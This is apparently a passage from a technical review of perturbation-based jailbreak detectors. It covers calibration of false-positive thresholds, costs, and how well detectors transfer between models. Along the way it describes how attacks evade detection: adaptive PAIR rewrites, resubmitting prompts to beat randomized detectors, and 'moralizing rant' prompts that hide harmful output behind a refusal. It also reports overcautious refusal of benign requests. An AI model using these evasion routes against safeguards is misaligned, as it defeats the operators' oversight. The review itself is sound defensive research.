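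An operator can set a false-positive budget without estimating the harm from each kind of error or how often attacks occur, and the resulting threshold doesn't depend on which attacks the operator collected. Its weakness is that it doesn't guarantee any particular catch rate. Some recent detectors combine a budget with labelled attacks. *SALLIE* (2026), which reads a model's internal states instead of perturbing prompts, chose the settings that missed the fewest attacks while keeping validation false positives at or below 0.1%. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), which monitors streams of prompts rather than comparing perturbed copies, uses the lowest threshold on a fixed grid that keeps two kinds of false alarm within preset caps.

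### How Gradient Cuff spends its false-positive budget

Gradient Cuff is a perturbation-based detector whose threshold comes from a false-positive budget. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, start from the observation that a model may refuse a jailbreak on one attempt and comply on the next, because it samples its responses at random. They define the refusal loss of a prompt as the probability that the model does not refuse it. The detector estimates this by sampling *N* responses and counting those that contain a stock refusal phrase:

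*f*(*x*) = 1 − (number of refusals) / *N*.

Despite the word "loss", a high value means that the model usually answers.

Before perturbing a prompt, the detector rejects it if *f*(*x*) is below 0.5. Hu and colleagues used ten responses, so this step rejects a prompt when at least six of them are refusals.

A prompt that passes then goes through a perturbation test. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the detector adds the same small random vector to the embedding of every token in the prompt. It samples another *N* responses and sees how far the refusal loss has moved. After repeating this with *P* random vectors, it combines the results into an estimated gradient, which describes how steeply the refusal loss changes around the prompt:

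*g*(*x*) = Σ [(*f*(*x* shifted by μ**u**ᵢ) − *f*(*x*)) / μ] **u**ᵢ, summed over *i* = 1 to *P*.

Here **u**ᵢ is a random vector, and μ, which is 0.02 in the main experiments, sets the perturbation strength. The detection score is the length, or norm, of *g*(*x*).

Suppose the model answers a jailbreak in nine of ten samples, but in only four of ten after one shift. The loss has fallen by 0.5, and dividing by 0.02 gives a slope of −25 in that direction. If the model answers a bread recipe question every time, with or without the noise, every term is zero and so is the score. The detector relies on the same fragility assumption, applied to embeddings instead of characters. It needs access to embeddings, so only someone who can run the model's weights directly can use it.

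Both steps can refuse a legitimate user, so prompts rejected in the first step count towards the false-positive rate. A 5% target on 200 benign validation prompts allows ten rejections. If the first step rejects three, the gradient test can reject seven more. The procedure sorts the remaining prompts' gradient norms from highest to lowest and sets the threshold at the eighth, which leaves seven above it. If the first step alone rejected more than ten, no gradient threshold could meet the target.

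Hu and colleagues took their benign prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They held out 100 for testing and used the rest for validation. They tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna against six kinds of attack: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP (branching rewrites of a request), translation into other languages, and Base64 encoding, which turns the request into a string of letters and digits. The table shows averages over the six attacks.

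| Setting | Llama 2 false-positive rate | Llama 2 catch rate | Vicuna false-positive rate | Vicuna catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 1.2% | 69.8% | 0.8% | 29.6% |
| Both steps, 1% target | 1.2% | 79.7% | 1.0% | 53.6% |
| Both steps, 5% target | 2.2% | 88.3% | 3.4% | 74.3% |

The gradient test improves detection, especially on Vicuna, where it raised the catch rate by 24 points with almost no increase in false alarms. The catch rates include attacks that the model would have refused anyway. Vicuna with no defence refused 23.3% of the attacks.

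Catch rates also vary widely between attack families, which the averages don't show. At the 5% target on Vicuna, the detector caught every Base64 attack and 89.2% of GCG attacks, but only 57.0% of TAP and 49.2% of AutoDAN attacks. In another comparison, Hu and colleagues lowered the target to 3.4%. The measured false-positive rate on Vicuna fell only from 3.4% to 2.6%, but the catch rate for AutoDAN fell from 49.2% to 24.0%. Many AutoDAN prompts evidently score close to the threshold, so a small change in the target greatly changes how many the detector catches.

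Hu and colleagues report that Gradient Cuff catches more attacks than SmoothLLM, which caught 76.3% on Llama 2 and 41.3% on Vicuna with 110 copies of each prompt and 20% of characters swapped. But the detectors were compared at different false-positive rates, and SmoothLLM's were lower, at 0.4% and 0%. When Gradient Cuff's target is set to 1%, its lead shrinks from 12 points to about 3 on Llama 2 and from 33 points to 12 on Vicuna, and SmoothLLM still has slightly fewer false alarms.

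The detector can need *N*(*P* + 1) responses per prompt, where *N* is the number of samples per direction and *P* is the number of noise directions. At the main settings of ten for each, that is 110 responses. Hu and colleagues found that adding noise directions helped more than adding samples per direction. At a 10% target false-positive rate, going from 10 to 40 responses raised the average catch rate by 13.7 points when the extra responses came from new directions, and by 2.6 points when they came from more samples per direction.

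They also tried adaptive attacks. Modifying GCG to keep the model's response stable under noise barely helped it evade detection, because its gradient norms stayed well above the threshold. On Vicuna the threshold was 131, and three-quarters of the modified attacks had gradient norms above 375. But a version of PAIR that kept rewriting its prompt until it got past the detector cut the catch rate on Vicuna from 69.4% to 35.6%.

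### How far the true rate can drift from the target

Setting a threshold from a budget amounts to choosing a quantile of the benign scores. Tehabsim and colleagues write the rule as

threshold = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of the benign calibration set,

and the detector flags anything higher. They used budgets of 5% and 1%, and their curated calibration set had 200 prompts. For a 5% budget and 200 prompts, the threshold is the 190th smallest score, which leaves ten above it.

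Exactly 5% of the calibration prompts then score above the threshold, but another 200 prompts from the same source would have put it somewhere else. Statisticians know exactly how much it varies. Imagine replacing each benign score with the share of all benign traffic that scores higher. For continuous scores, which have no ties, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the detector. The true false-positive rate is therefore the *k*-th largest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1, where *k* is the threshold's position counting from the lowest score. That quantity follows a known distribution:

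true false-positive rate ~ Beta(*n* − *k* + 1, *k*).

*Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) gives an equivalent formula and credits it to a 2012 paper by Vovk. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use a calibration set in this way to control error rates.

The next table applies the formula to two sizes of calibration set.

| Benign prompts | Target | Scores above threshold | Average true rate | Range in 95% of calibrations |
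|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 10 | 5.5% | 2.8% to 9.0% |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 1.5% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 5.1% | 3.8% to 6.5% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 1.1% | 0.6% to 1.8% |

With 200 calibration prompts, an operator aiming for a 1% false-positive rate could easily block three times as many legitimate users as intended. Only two scores lie above the threshold at 1%, so one or two unusual prompts largely determine where it falls. The relative error is more than twice as large as at 5%, and matching the relative precision that 200 prompts give at 5% would take about 1,050 prompts. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes, which looks reasonable for a 5% target but somewhat low for 1%.

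Moving the threshold up by one place, to the 191st of 200 scores for a 5% target or the 199th for a 1% target, brings the average true false-positive rate just under the target. The range of possible true rates barely narrows, and for the 5% target it still runs from 2.4% to 8.4%.

An operator who wants to be confident of staying under the limit needs a larger safety margin. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets and chose each threshold so that at most 5% of the benign examples scored above it. In about half of the data sets the true rate exceeded 5%. Their remedy is to choose the smallest *k* for which

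Σ C(*n*, *j*) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

is no greater than a tolerance δ. The sum is the probability that the true rate exceeds α.

With 200 prompts, a 5% limit and a 5% tolerance, the rule selects the 196th score, leaving four above it instead of ten. The true false-positive rate then averages about 2.5%. The operator can be more confident that the limit holds, but the detector catches fewer attacks. The rule also requires a minimum sample size, because with too few prompts even the highest benign score may be too low a threshold. At a 5% tolerance, the minimum is 59 benign prompts for a 5% limit, 299 for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit like SALLIE's. With only 200 prompts and a 1% limit, setting the threshold at the highest score would still leave a 13% chance of exceeding the limit.

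Checking the result on a test set adds more noise because a finite test set only estimates the true rate, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains. Hu and colleagues tested 100 benign prompts. A detector with a true rate of exactly 5% would flag two or fewer out of 100 about one time in eight, so their measured rate of 2.2% on Llama 2 isn't strong evidence that the detector's true rate is below its 5% target.

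All of these calculations assume that future prompts come from the same source as the calibration set. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds calibrated on curated prompts often produced false-positive rates above the chosen limit on real users' traffic.

### Scores that come in steps, and decisions that change

The Beta formula assumes that no two prompts have the same score. Detectors that count refusals produce many ties, so their thresholds can achieve only certain false-positive rates. Suppose a detector makes ten copies of each of 200 benign prompts and gets these results.

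| Flag a prompt at | Benign prompts flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 refusal or more | 30 | 15% |
| 2 or more | 12 | 6% |
| 3 or more | 5 | 2.5% |
| 4 or more | 2 | 1% |

No threshold gives a false-positive rate of exactly 5%. An operator who allows at most 5% has to require three refusals, which gives a rate of 2.5% but misses any attack that produces exactly two. When scores are tied, Tong and colleagues' formula still gives a safe upper limit on the probability, but no longer its exact value.

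More copies would make the steps finer. The operator could also randomly flag about 71% of prompts with exactly two refusals, which would bring the average false-positive rate to 5%, but two users who sent the same prompt could then get different outcomes by chance.

Randomized detectors already have this problem to some extent, because each run makes new edits or samples new responses. For example, a detector might make ten edited copies of a prompt and flag it if the model refuses at least three of them. If the model refuses 15% of edited copies of a benign prompt, the detector flags that prompt on about 18% of attempts. A user whose prompt was blocked may therefore get through by sending it again unchanged.

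Attackers can retry too. If the model refuses 30% of an attack's edited copies, the same detector catches the attack 62% of the time on any one attempt. An attacker who submits it five times has a 91% chance of getting past the detector at least once, assuming fresh edits each time. Published catch rates usually describe single attempts, so they overstate the protection against an attacker who retries.

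### When the score itself depends on calibration data

A perturbation-based detector that counts refusals needs calibration data only to set its threshold, because counting requires no fitting. Some detectors also use calibration data to construct the score, and too little data can then distort both the score and the threshold.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, tested this on RTV (Representation Trajectory Verification), a detector that uses a model's internal representations and does not perturb the prompt. RTV measures how closely those representations align with a direction associated with refusal, at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. Calibration prompts establish the typical numbers for harmless requests and for plain harmful requests. A prompt's score is its distance from the nearer group, adjusted for correlations among the numbers.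 Jailbreaks should score high because they should resemble neither group.

Derya and Sunar varied the number of calibration prompts per group while aiming for a 5% false-positive rate. They used 164 attack prompts from JB-GCG, a variant of GCG that they had designed to beat another detector. The protected model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

| Prompts per group | Threshold | Catch rate |
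|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.03 | 79.3% |
| 20 | 5.19 | 100% |
| 30 | 4.80 | 97.0% |
| 50 | 4.49 | 100% |
| 100 | 4.71 | 100% |

With ten prompts per group, the threshold was more than twice as high as in the other rows, and RTV missed 34 of the 164 attacks. With 20 or more prompts per group, the threshold was between about 4.5 and 5.2. Derya and Sunar attribute the failure with ten prompts to a poor estimate of how the 15 numbers vary together, which inflated the distances and raised the threshold.

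In this test, Derya and Sunar set each threshold on the 200 non-jailbreak test prompts, not on the 10 to 100 prompts per group that they used to build RTV's score. This is why the false-positive rates on the harmless and harmful test prompts average exactly 5% in every row. The experiment therefore shows how much data the score needs, but it doesn't show that 20 benign prompts are enough to set a threshold, because it leaves out most of the sampling error that an operator with 20 prompts would face when choosing the quantile. Extending this lesson to perturbation-based detectors is an inference, and it applies mainly to designs that learn part of their score from data.

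## What does the detector cost legitimate users?

A perturbation-based detector blocks some legitimate users' prompts, may worsen the answers to prompts that pass, and makes the service slower and more expensive. JailGuard's default settings flag 13.83% of benign prompts, so if one prompt in a thousand is an attack, more than 99% of its alarms are false. Detectors that read a single response are much cheaper to run. An operator can also run the perturbation-based detector only on prompts that a cheaper one has already flagged.

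### Why harmless prompts get high scores

JailGuard, Zhang and colleagues' detector, raises false alarms because of how it computes its score. It converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar that response is to each of the others. It compares these similarity profiles in pairs using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference, and flags the prompt if any pair differs by 0.02 or more. The score is therefore, in effect, the largest difference between any two profiles.

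One unusual response is therefore enough to flag a prompt. This helps catch attacks that survive most edits. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, edits broke the attack in only one of SmoothLLM's eight copies, so the majority vote let it through. JailGuard can catch such an attack from the one copy where it failed, but it can also flag a benign prompt because of one odd response.

Open-ended requests are the clearest source of false alarms. Zhang and colleagues give the example "Suggest some names for a friendly group in telegram", which produces very different names each time. Even a factual question can cause a false alarm. When they asked whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole, over 70% of the copies got the same sentence in reply. With enough copies, though, one got a correct answer in quite different words, which raised the score to 0.11, more than five times the threshold.

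An odd answer is more likely to appear when there are more copies. If each copy of a benign prompt has a 2% chance of drawing one, eight copies will produce at least one about 15% of the time, and 32 copies about 48% of the time. Under a majority vote, extra copies instead dilute a stray response. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, going from 2 copies to 32 raised JailGuard's catch rate from 66.25% to 100%, but for most types of alteration, accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 copies and then fell as false alarms accumulated. An operator who adds copies to JailGuard should probably raise the threshold too.

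Heavy rewording causes false alarms because it changes the question, just as rotating an image can change what it shows. In one demonstration, JailGuard's synonym replacement turned "hypothetical story" into "supposititious fib". The table compares several alterations on the same data. The pass rates for punctuation and targeted insertion are calculated from Zhang and colleagues' published accuracy and catch rates.

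| Alteration | Catch rate | Benign prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | 79.30% | 72.48% |
| Translation into another language and back | 83.43% | 79.27% |
| Punctuation insertion | 65.70% | about 92% |
| Targeted insertion | 79.15% | about 88% |
| Combined policy | 86.10% | 86.17% |

Targeted insertion adds short strings throughout the prompt, but five times as often in the three sentences with the most repeated words. Jailbreak templates tend to be more repetitive than ordinary questions, so the insertions mostly damage attacks. Targeted insertion catches almost the same share of attacks as synonym replacement while blocking less than half as many benign prompts.

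The combined policy randomly chooses punctuation insertion, targeted insertion or translation for each copy of a prompt. This mixture can cause errors because copies altered in different ways can draw different answers to a harmless question. Using only the best alteration for each prompt would have eliminated most of the policy's errors, raising accuracy from 86.14% to 95.89%, but a detector can't know in advance which alteration that is. Zhang and colleagues also chose the mixture and threshold using 70% of the data in their reported results, so the pass rate on new prompts may be lower.

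### Harmless prompts that the model refuses

If the model refuses every copy of a prompt, JailGuard flags the prompt whatever its divergence score, because refusals resemble one another and would score low. It therefore treats a harmless request that the model always refuses as an attack. It is also likely to flag a request that the model refuses only sometimes, since a refusal differs sharply from an answer.

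How often this happens depends on the model. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences, includes 100 benign requests to test whether a model or defence is too cautious. With no defence, Vicuna refused 9% of them and Llama 2 more than 60%. The defences tested, including erase-and-check, did not raise these rates substantially. This is weak reassurance for Llama 2, which already refused most of the requests.

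A perturbation-based detector does not necessarily flag a prompt just because it contains alarming words. Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on a request for web code that imitates "a fake chatbot", which other detectors blocked. Its divergences stayed between 0.002 and 0.013, below the threshold, under every type of alteration. When they asked a language model to judge prompts directly, it let through only 62.40% of the benign ones. It flagged a request for wines to serve with ribeye steak, apparently because the user wanted the list in "bullets".

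Individual examples can't establish a false-positive rate for prompts like these. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak guardrails, includes 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that resemble harmful ones. It also includes 805 general instructions from AlpacaEval. Results on the two sets are more useful to an operator separately, because averaging them would give harmful-sounding requests far more weight than they have in most traffic.

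Detectors that count refusals can also count a confused reply as a refusal. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* tested SmoothLLM on Llama 2 with short factual questions, such as one about the final goal of the Apollo projects. SmoothLLM flagged 90.70% of the questions when 10% of characters were swapped, and 73.95% when one continuous block was altered instead. The test identified refusals by stock phrases such as "Sorry", so it would also have counted apologies for not understanding a garbled question, which may explain much of the result.

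Hu and colleagues, by contrast, report that SmoothLLM can achieve a very low false-positive rate. The two tests used different benign prompts and may have counted refusals differently. The results are so far apart that neither is a safe guide to what another operator's users would experience.

### How rare attacks affect the value of an alarm

Zhang and colleagues included three benign prompts for every two attacks because benign prompts are more common in the real world. Attacks still make up 40% of their data, which is probably a far larger share than most chatbots receive. In the next table, JailGuard's catch rate stays at 86.10% and its false-positive rate at 13.83%, and only the share of attacks changes.

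| Attacks as a share of prompts | Attacks flagged per 100,000 prompts | Benign prompts flagged per 100,000 prompts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 34,440 | 8,298 | 80.6% |
| 1% | 861 | 13,692 | 5.9% |
| 0.1% | 86 | 13,816 | 0.6% |

If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, a person reviewing the alarms would have to read about 160 harmless prompts for every real attack. If the operator blocked flagged prompts automatically, someone who sent 20 benign prompts would have about a 95% chance of having at least one blocked, assuming independent errors. People who mostly make open-ended requests would have prompts blocked more often.

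For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector has to flag as many benign prompts as attacks. That requires

*F* = *pC* / (1 − *p*) = 0.001 × 0.861 / 0.999 ≈ 0.09%,

where *p* is the share of attacks, *C* the catch rate and *F* the false-positive rate. JailGuard's measured rate is about 160 times higher.

A higher threshold would also lower the catch rate, so the false-positive rate would have to be lower still, at about 0.05% if the catch rate fell to 50%. By Tong and colleagues' rule, an operator needs well over 3,000 benign calibration prompts to set a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate below 0.09% with 95% confidence.

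### Worse answers, delay and expense

The false-positive rate measures only how often the detector blocks legitimate prompts. *SelfGrader* (2026), which presents a detector that reads a model's token scores instead of perturbing the prompt, reports each method's delay and memory use alongside the false-positive rate. The quality of the answers users receive also has to be measured separately.

Hu and colleagues found that SmoothLLM greatly reduced scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, even though its false-positive rate in their tests was low. They attribute the drop to the way SmoothLLM alters the question, which also explains its losses on the benchmarks described earlier. Their own detector, Gradient Cuff, didn't affect the model's performance on the questions it let through, so its losses at a 5% false-positive target came from blocked questions. JailGuard can also avoid this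 harm, because the system can discard the answers to the altered copies and return the answer to the original prompt.

Generating those discarded answers is expensive. By default, JailGuard makes eight perturbed copies of each prompt, and the model has to respond to all of them in addition to producing the response the user sees. Zhang and colleagues report that each copy uses about 450 tokens and the whole check uses 3,600 to 4,000, which cost about one cent at GPT-3.5 prices. A service with a million prompts a day would pay $10,000 a day at that price. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, that would be about $12 for every attack caught. Longer responses or a more expensive model would increase the cost.

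The check takes one to two seconds if the system processes all eight copies together, and roughly eight times as long if it processes them one at a time. Processing them together needs more memory. On MiniGPT-4, which accepts images and text, eight copies added 3.95 GB, or 25.2% of the memory the model itself used. *SoK* notes that any guardrail that inspects responses has to wait for them, and predicts that methods using several altered copies will lengthen the delay. A chatbot that normally displays its answer word by word could not show the first word until the check finished.

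Operators can reduce this overhead by making fewer copies or stopping early. Zhang and colleagues suggest four to six copies when resources are limited, which they say lowers accuracy slightly. RA-LLM can make up to 20 copies, but it stops once there are enough refusals to decide. On Llama 2 it averaged about ten.

### Detectors that need only one response

Two detectors from 2025 don't compare perturbed copies. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* introduces one of them, SPD (Single Pass Detection), which uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its first few output tokens. A response to a benign prompt usually has one or two likely openings, whereas an attack tends to spread the probability over more of them. SPD records the 50 highest probabilities at each of the first five positions, and a small trained classifier uses these 250 numbers to decide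 whether the prompt is an attack.

The next table compares SPD with two perturbation-based methods. GCG and AutoDAN are attacks, while AlpacaEval and QNLI, the set of short factual questions, contain benign prompts.

| Detector and model | GCG caught | AutoDAN caught | AlpacaEval flagged | QNLI flagged | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM (swaps), Llama 2 | 99.75% | 92.67% | 57.75% | 90.70% | 19.71 |
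| RA-LLM, Llama 2 | 99.25% | 100% | 23.75% | 54.90% | 4.12 |
| SPD, Llama 2 | 99.75% | 100% | 0.25% | 0% | 0.23 |
| SmoothLLM (swaps), Vicuna | 99.67% | 32.25% | 12.50% | 46.05% | 23.07 |
| RA-LLM, Vicuna | 98.67% | 64.75% | 10.00% | 33.90% | 4.38 |
| SPD, Vicuna | 99.00% | 95.75% | 12.50% | 11.65% | 0.36 |

On Llama 2, SPD wrongly flagged one of 2,400 benign prompts, or about 0.04%. That is below the 0.09% calculated above, although one error is also compatible with a true rate of about 0.2%. On Vicuna, SPD's false-positive rate was close to JailGuard's.

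SPD's classifier was trained on different prompts from the same attack methods and benign sources as the test prompts, an advantage the perturbation-based methods did not have. SPD flagged 67.60% of coding prompts on Vicuna when its training data included none. Adding 200 coding examples to the training data reduced that to 8.60%. On Llama 2, the rate was only 0.20% even without the extra examples.

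SPD also needs access to token probabilities, which some providers restrict. With only the five highest probabilities available at each position, it caught 91.20% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini and flagged 13.33% of benign prompts.

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* describes the other detector, FJD (Free Jailbreak Detection), which places a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before the prompt and measures the model's confidence in only the first token of its response. Low confidence suggests an attack. Some models give their first token a probability close to 1 whatever the prompt, so FJD rescales the model's raw scores to make differences in confidence clearer.

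On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, FJD had an AUROC of 0.96 against AutoDAN and 0.99 against Cipher, which hides requests in code. SmoothLLM scored 0.82 and 0.50. On Vicuna, FJD scored only 0.80 and 0.86. AUROC doesn't measure how many legitimate prompts FJD would block at a workable threshold.

FJD's main advantage is that it adds little running time. A set of benign prompts took 394 seconds with no detector, 396 with FJD and 1,568 with SmoothLLM. Users receive the response to the prompt with the added instruction, so FJD can change their answers slightly. Its answers stayed closer in meaning to the undefended ones than SmoothLLM's did, with an average similarity of 0.74 compared with 0.68.

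### Screening with a cheap detector first

An operator can run a cheap detector on every prompt and send only the prompts it marks to a costly one. If the system blocks a prompt only when both detectors flag it, the error rates combine by multiplication:

combined catch rate = *C*₁ × *C*₂

combined false-positive rate = *F*₁ × *F*₂.

*C*₁ and *F*₁ are the low-compute detector's rates on all prompts. *C*₂ and *F*₂ are the high-compute detector's rates on the prompts that the low-compute detector flagged. The high-compute detector's rates may differ on other prompts.

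Suppose a screen that takes little compute flags 95% of attacks and 10% of benign prompts, and JailGuard checks only the flagged prompts. If their errors are independent, together they catch 81.8% of attacks and wrongly flag 1.38% of benign prompts. The average benign prompt needs 0.8 extra responses instead of eight. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, precision rises from 0.6% to 5.6%, which still leaves about 17 false alarms for every attack caught.

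The two detectors' errors may not be independent. If JailGuard also flagged every benign prompt that the screen marked, the combined false-positive rate would stay at 10% and the second check would spare no legitimate users. Benign prompts that sound harmful could well trigger both detectors. But a screen that judges content is less likely to mark a request for group names, so it should filter out many of JailGuard's false alarms on open-ended prompts. An operator can find out how much the errors overlap only by measuring JailGuard's error rates on prompts that the screen has marked.

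The screen's threshold should be low, because the second detector can't catch an attack that the screen misses. If the screen flags a benign prompt, the only effect is an extra check, unless the second detector flags it too.

Anthropic has tested this two-stage arrangement on a large scale with classifiers that don't perturb prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a first-stage model that uses about a third as much compute as the second. Its threshold was low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Together the two stages used about 43% as much compute as running the second on everything (⅓ + 0.10), with the first accounting for about 77% of the total. People paid to look for jailbreaks found serious ones at almost the same rate as with an earlier single classifier, about nine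 per million attempts.

Anthropic's published results also offer a comparison for false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company's earlier system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to computing costs. Cunningham and colleagues' final version uses the model's internal signals for its first stage. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial alongside the live service and cost less than a fortieth as much as their single classifier.

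JailGuard's 13.83% is about 36 times Anthropic's earlier figure and more than 270 times its later one. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's classifiers screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few ordinary prompts touch on. JailGuard is designed to detect attacks on any subject, including attempts to hijack the model for another task.

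## Why does a threshold tuned on one model fail on another?

A perturbation-based detector scores a prompt by how a particular model responds to it, so the same prompt gets a new score when the model changes. If the new scores still separate attacks from harmless prompts, but at a different cutoff, recalibrating the threshold can fix the problem. Recalibration can't help when the scores no longer separate the two well. Both problems appeared when researchers ran JailGuard with its original thresholds on three other models.

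### What in the score depends on the model

Models differ in how readily they refuse, and a detector that counts refusals is very sensitive to that difference. By default, RA-LLM flags a prompt after four refusals in 20 copies. If the model refuses each copy independently, the chance of a flag rises steeply with the refusal rate.

| Share of copies the model refuses | Chance that RA-LLM flags the prompt |
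|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 30% | 89% |

Suppose one model refuses 5% of the edited copies of a harmless question and a more cautious model refuses 20%. The same rule almost never blocks the question on the first model and usually blocks it on the second.

The earlier comparison of SmoothLLM with SPD shows a similar pattern. With the same settings, SmoothLLM caught far more AutoDAN attacks on Llama 2 than on Vicuna, but it also flagged far more benign prompts. This would fit with Llama 2 refusing more prompts of all kinds, if it does.

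An attack's fragility also depends on the model. Robey and colleagues define *k*, the number of changed characters that defeats an adversarial suffix, for a given model. A defender who measures *k* on one model and uses it to choose the perturbation strength has no guarantee that the same strength will work on another.

JailGuard compares answers, so it is also affected by how much a model's answers vary from run to run. Some of that variation comes from the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. One odd answer among the eight copies of a prompt can be enough for a flag, so small differences between models have large effects. If the share of odd answers to harmless copies rises from 2% to 5%, the share of harmless prompts with at least one odd answer rises from about 15% to 34%. At 9%, it is 53%. An operator who raises the temperature can therefore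 increase false alarms without changing the detector.

The length and style of the answers matter because JailGuard represents each answer by the average of its word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for word meanings). One changed word shifts the average of an eight-word answer far more than that of a 200-word answer. If seven of the eight answers are identical, JailGuard's formula gives these scores for different degrees of similarity between the odd answer and the rest:

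| Similarity of the odd answer | Detection score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.012 |
| 0.7 | 0.031 |

The text threshold of 0.02 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.75. If a model answers in short phrases, a few different words can push the similarity below that level, while it may stay above if the model surrounds the same facts with standard phrasing.

Models also differ in how well they understand perturbed text. If a model misunderstands the perturbed copies of a harmless prompt, it gives odd answers, which raises the prompt's score. Better understanding keeps those scores low, but the model may also recover an attack's instructions and comply with every copy. It is therefore hard to predict whether better understanding would make the detector more or less accurate.

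### JailGuard on three other models

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) introduces a detector and compares it with JailGuard on three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The benign test set had 550 text prompts and 450 questions about photographs. The harmful set had 550 text prompts and 350 prompts with images.

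The researchers used JailGuard's default eight copies, its default mixture of alterations, and its thresholds of 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images. Zhang and colleagues had tuned those thresholds on GPT-3.5 and MiniGPT-4.

| Model | Catch rate | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6, 7 billion parameters | 86.0% | 35.3% | 0.778 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 60.0% | 21.6% | 0.762 |
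| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 64.1% | 51.9% | 0.440 |

All three models received the same prompts, so the differences between rows come mainly from the models.

The detector has almost the same AUROC on LLaVA and InternVL3, but the same threshold produces very different operating points. On InternVL3, the detector misses more attacks and raises fewer false alarms, evidently because InternVL3's scores are lower overall. The problem appears to be the threshold, so an operator moving from LLaVA to InternVL3 could lower it and catch many of the missed attacks, but would also get more false alarms.

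On Qwen2.5-VL, the detector's scores rank inputs worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.44. Flagging low scores instead of high ones would raise the AUROC only to 0.56.

A stricter threshold would not fix the detector on Qwen either. At a false-positive rate of 51.9%, it catches 64.1% of attacks, which is better than chance. But the area under the whole ROC curve is only 0.44, so the curve must fall below chance elsewhere. If both results come from the same scores, the detector's average catch rate across all false-positive rates below 51.9% is at most about 25%, compared with 26% for flagging prompts at random.

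Detectors that don't perturb the prompt can have the same problem. GradSafe, which the researchers also tested, compares a prompt's gradients (the changes to the model that would make a compliant answer more likely) with those of known unsafe prompts. With the fixed threshold from its original paper, it flagged between 45% and 65% of the benign prompts on the three models, although its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.80. GradSafe's scores helped separate unsafe prompts from benign ones, but its threshold was much too low for this test.

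### Why the scores stopped separating attacks

The researchers traced JailGuard's poor results to attacks that draw consistent answers, harmless images that draw inconsistent answers, and answers that share a long opening.

An attack can succeed on every edited copy of a prompt. In one example, the prompt asked for ways to analyse facial features to predict someone's personality. The model gave similar advice in response to the edited versions, so the divergence was low and JailGuard let the prompt through. The researchers found that LLaVA often complied consistently with FigStep attacks, which put a harmful request into an image as text.

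Attacks can also score low because the model refuses them. Qwen refused most copies of attacks that hide adversarial noise in an image, and the refusals were so similar that these attacks got low scores. The researchers note that the model is safe in such cases, even though the test counts a low score as a missed attack.

One attack told the model to begin with a "moralizing rant", then start a new paragraph and ignore the rules. One response was an ordinary refusal, while another began with a similar refusal but went on to give harmful content. The two responses looked alike because the shared opening dominated their average word vectors.

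As a simplified example, suppose seven copies of a prompt get the same refusal, and the eighth gets that refusal followed by harmful text whose average vector is unrelated to the refusal's. The harmful text must then make up about 47% of the eighth response before the score reaches 0.02. Real English passages have more similar average vectors than this, so the harmful text would probably have to make up an even larger share. A model that lectures before complying can therefore be harder for JailGuard to protect than one that complies immediately.

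Harmless images cause the opposite error, false alarms. JailGuard's default mixture rotates 34% of image copies by up to 180 degrees, so about 96% of images have at least one rotated copy among their eight. The researchers say rotation can change the model's answer and blame it for many false positives on VizWiz, the dataset that supplied the photographs.

The paper's example is a request to read a blurry CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to block bots. The model read it as "takrth 1863", "lartc 1863" and "anrth 1863" on different rotated copies. The paper attributes the disagreement to the blurred text, so the answers might have varied even without rotation.

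Photographs can't account for all of Qwen's false alarms. The detector flagged about 519 of the 1,000 benign prompts, but only 450 of the 1,000 included photographs. Even if it flagged every prompt with a photograph, it also flagged at least 69 of the 550 text prompts, or about one in eight. InternVL3 received the same kinds of altered photographs and had less than half as many false alarms, so the effect of the alterations also depends on the model.

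### Was the comparison fair to JailGuard?

The two studies count different things as attacks. Zhang and colleagues kept only jailbreaks that had already succeeded against the model under test. An automated judge had to give the model's response the highest harmfulness score, and then people checked it. Only two of the 300 prompts generated with a method called DeepInception passed.

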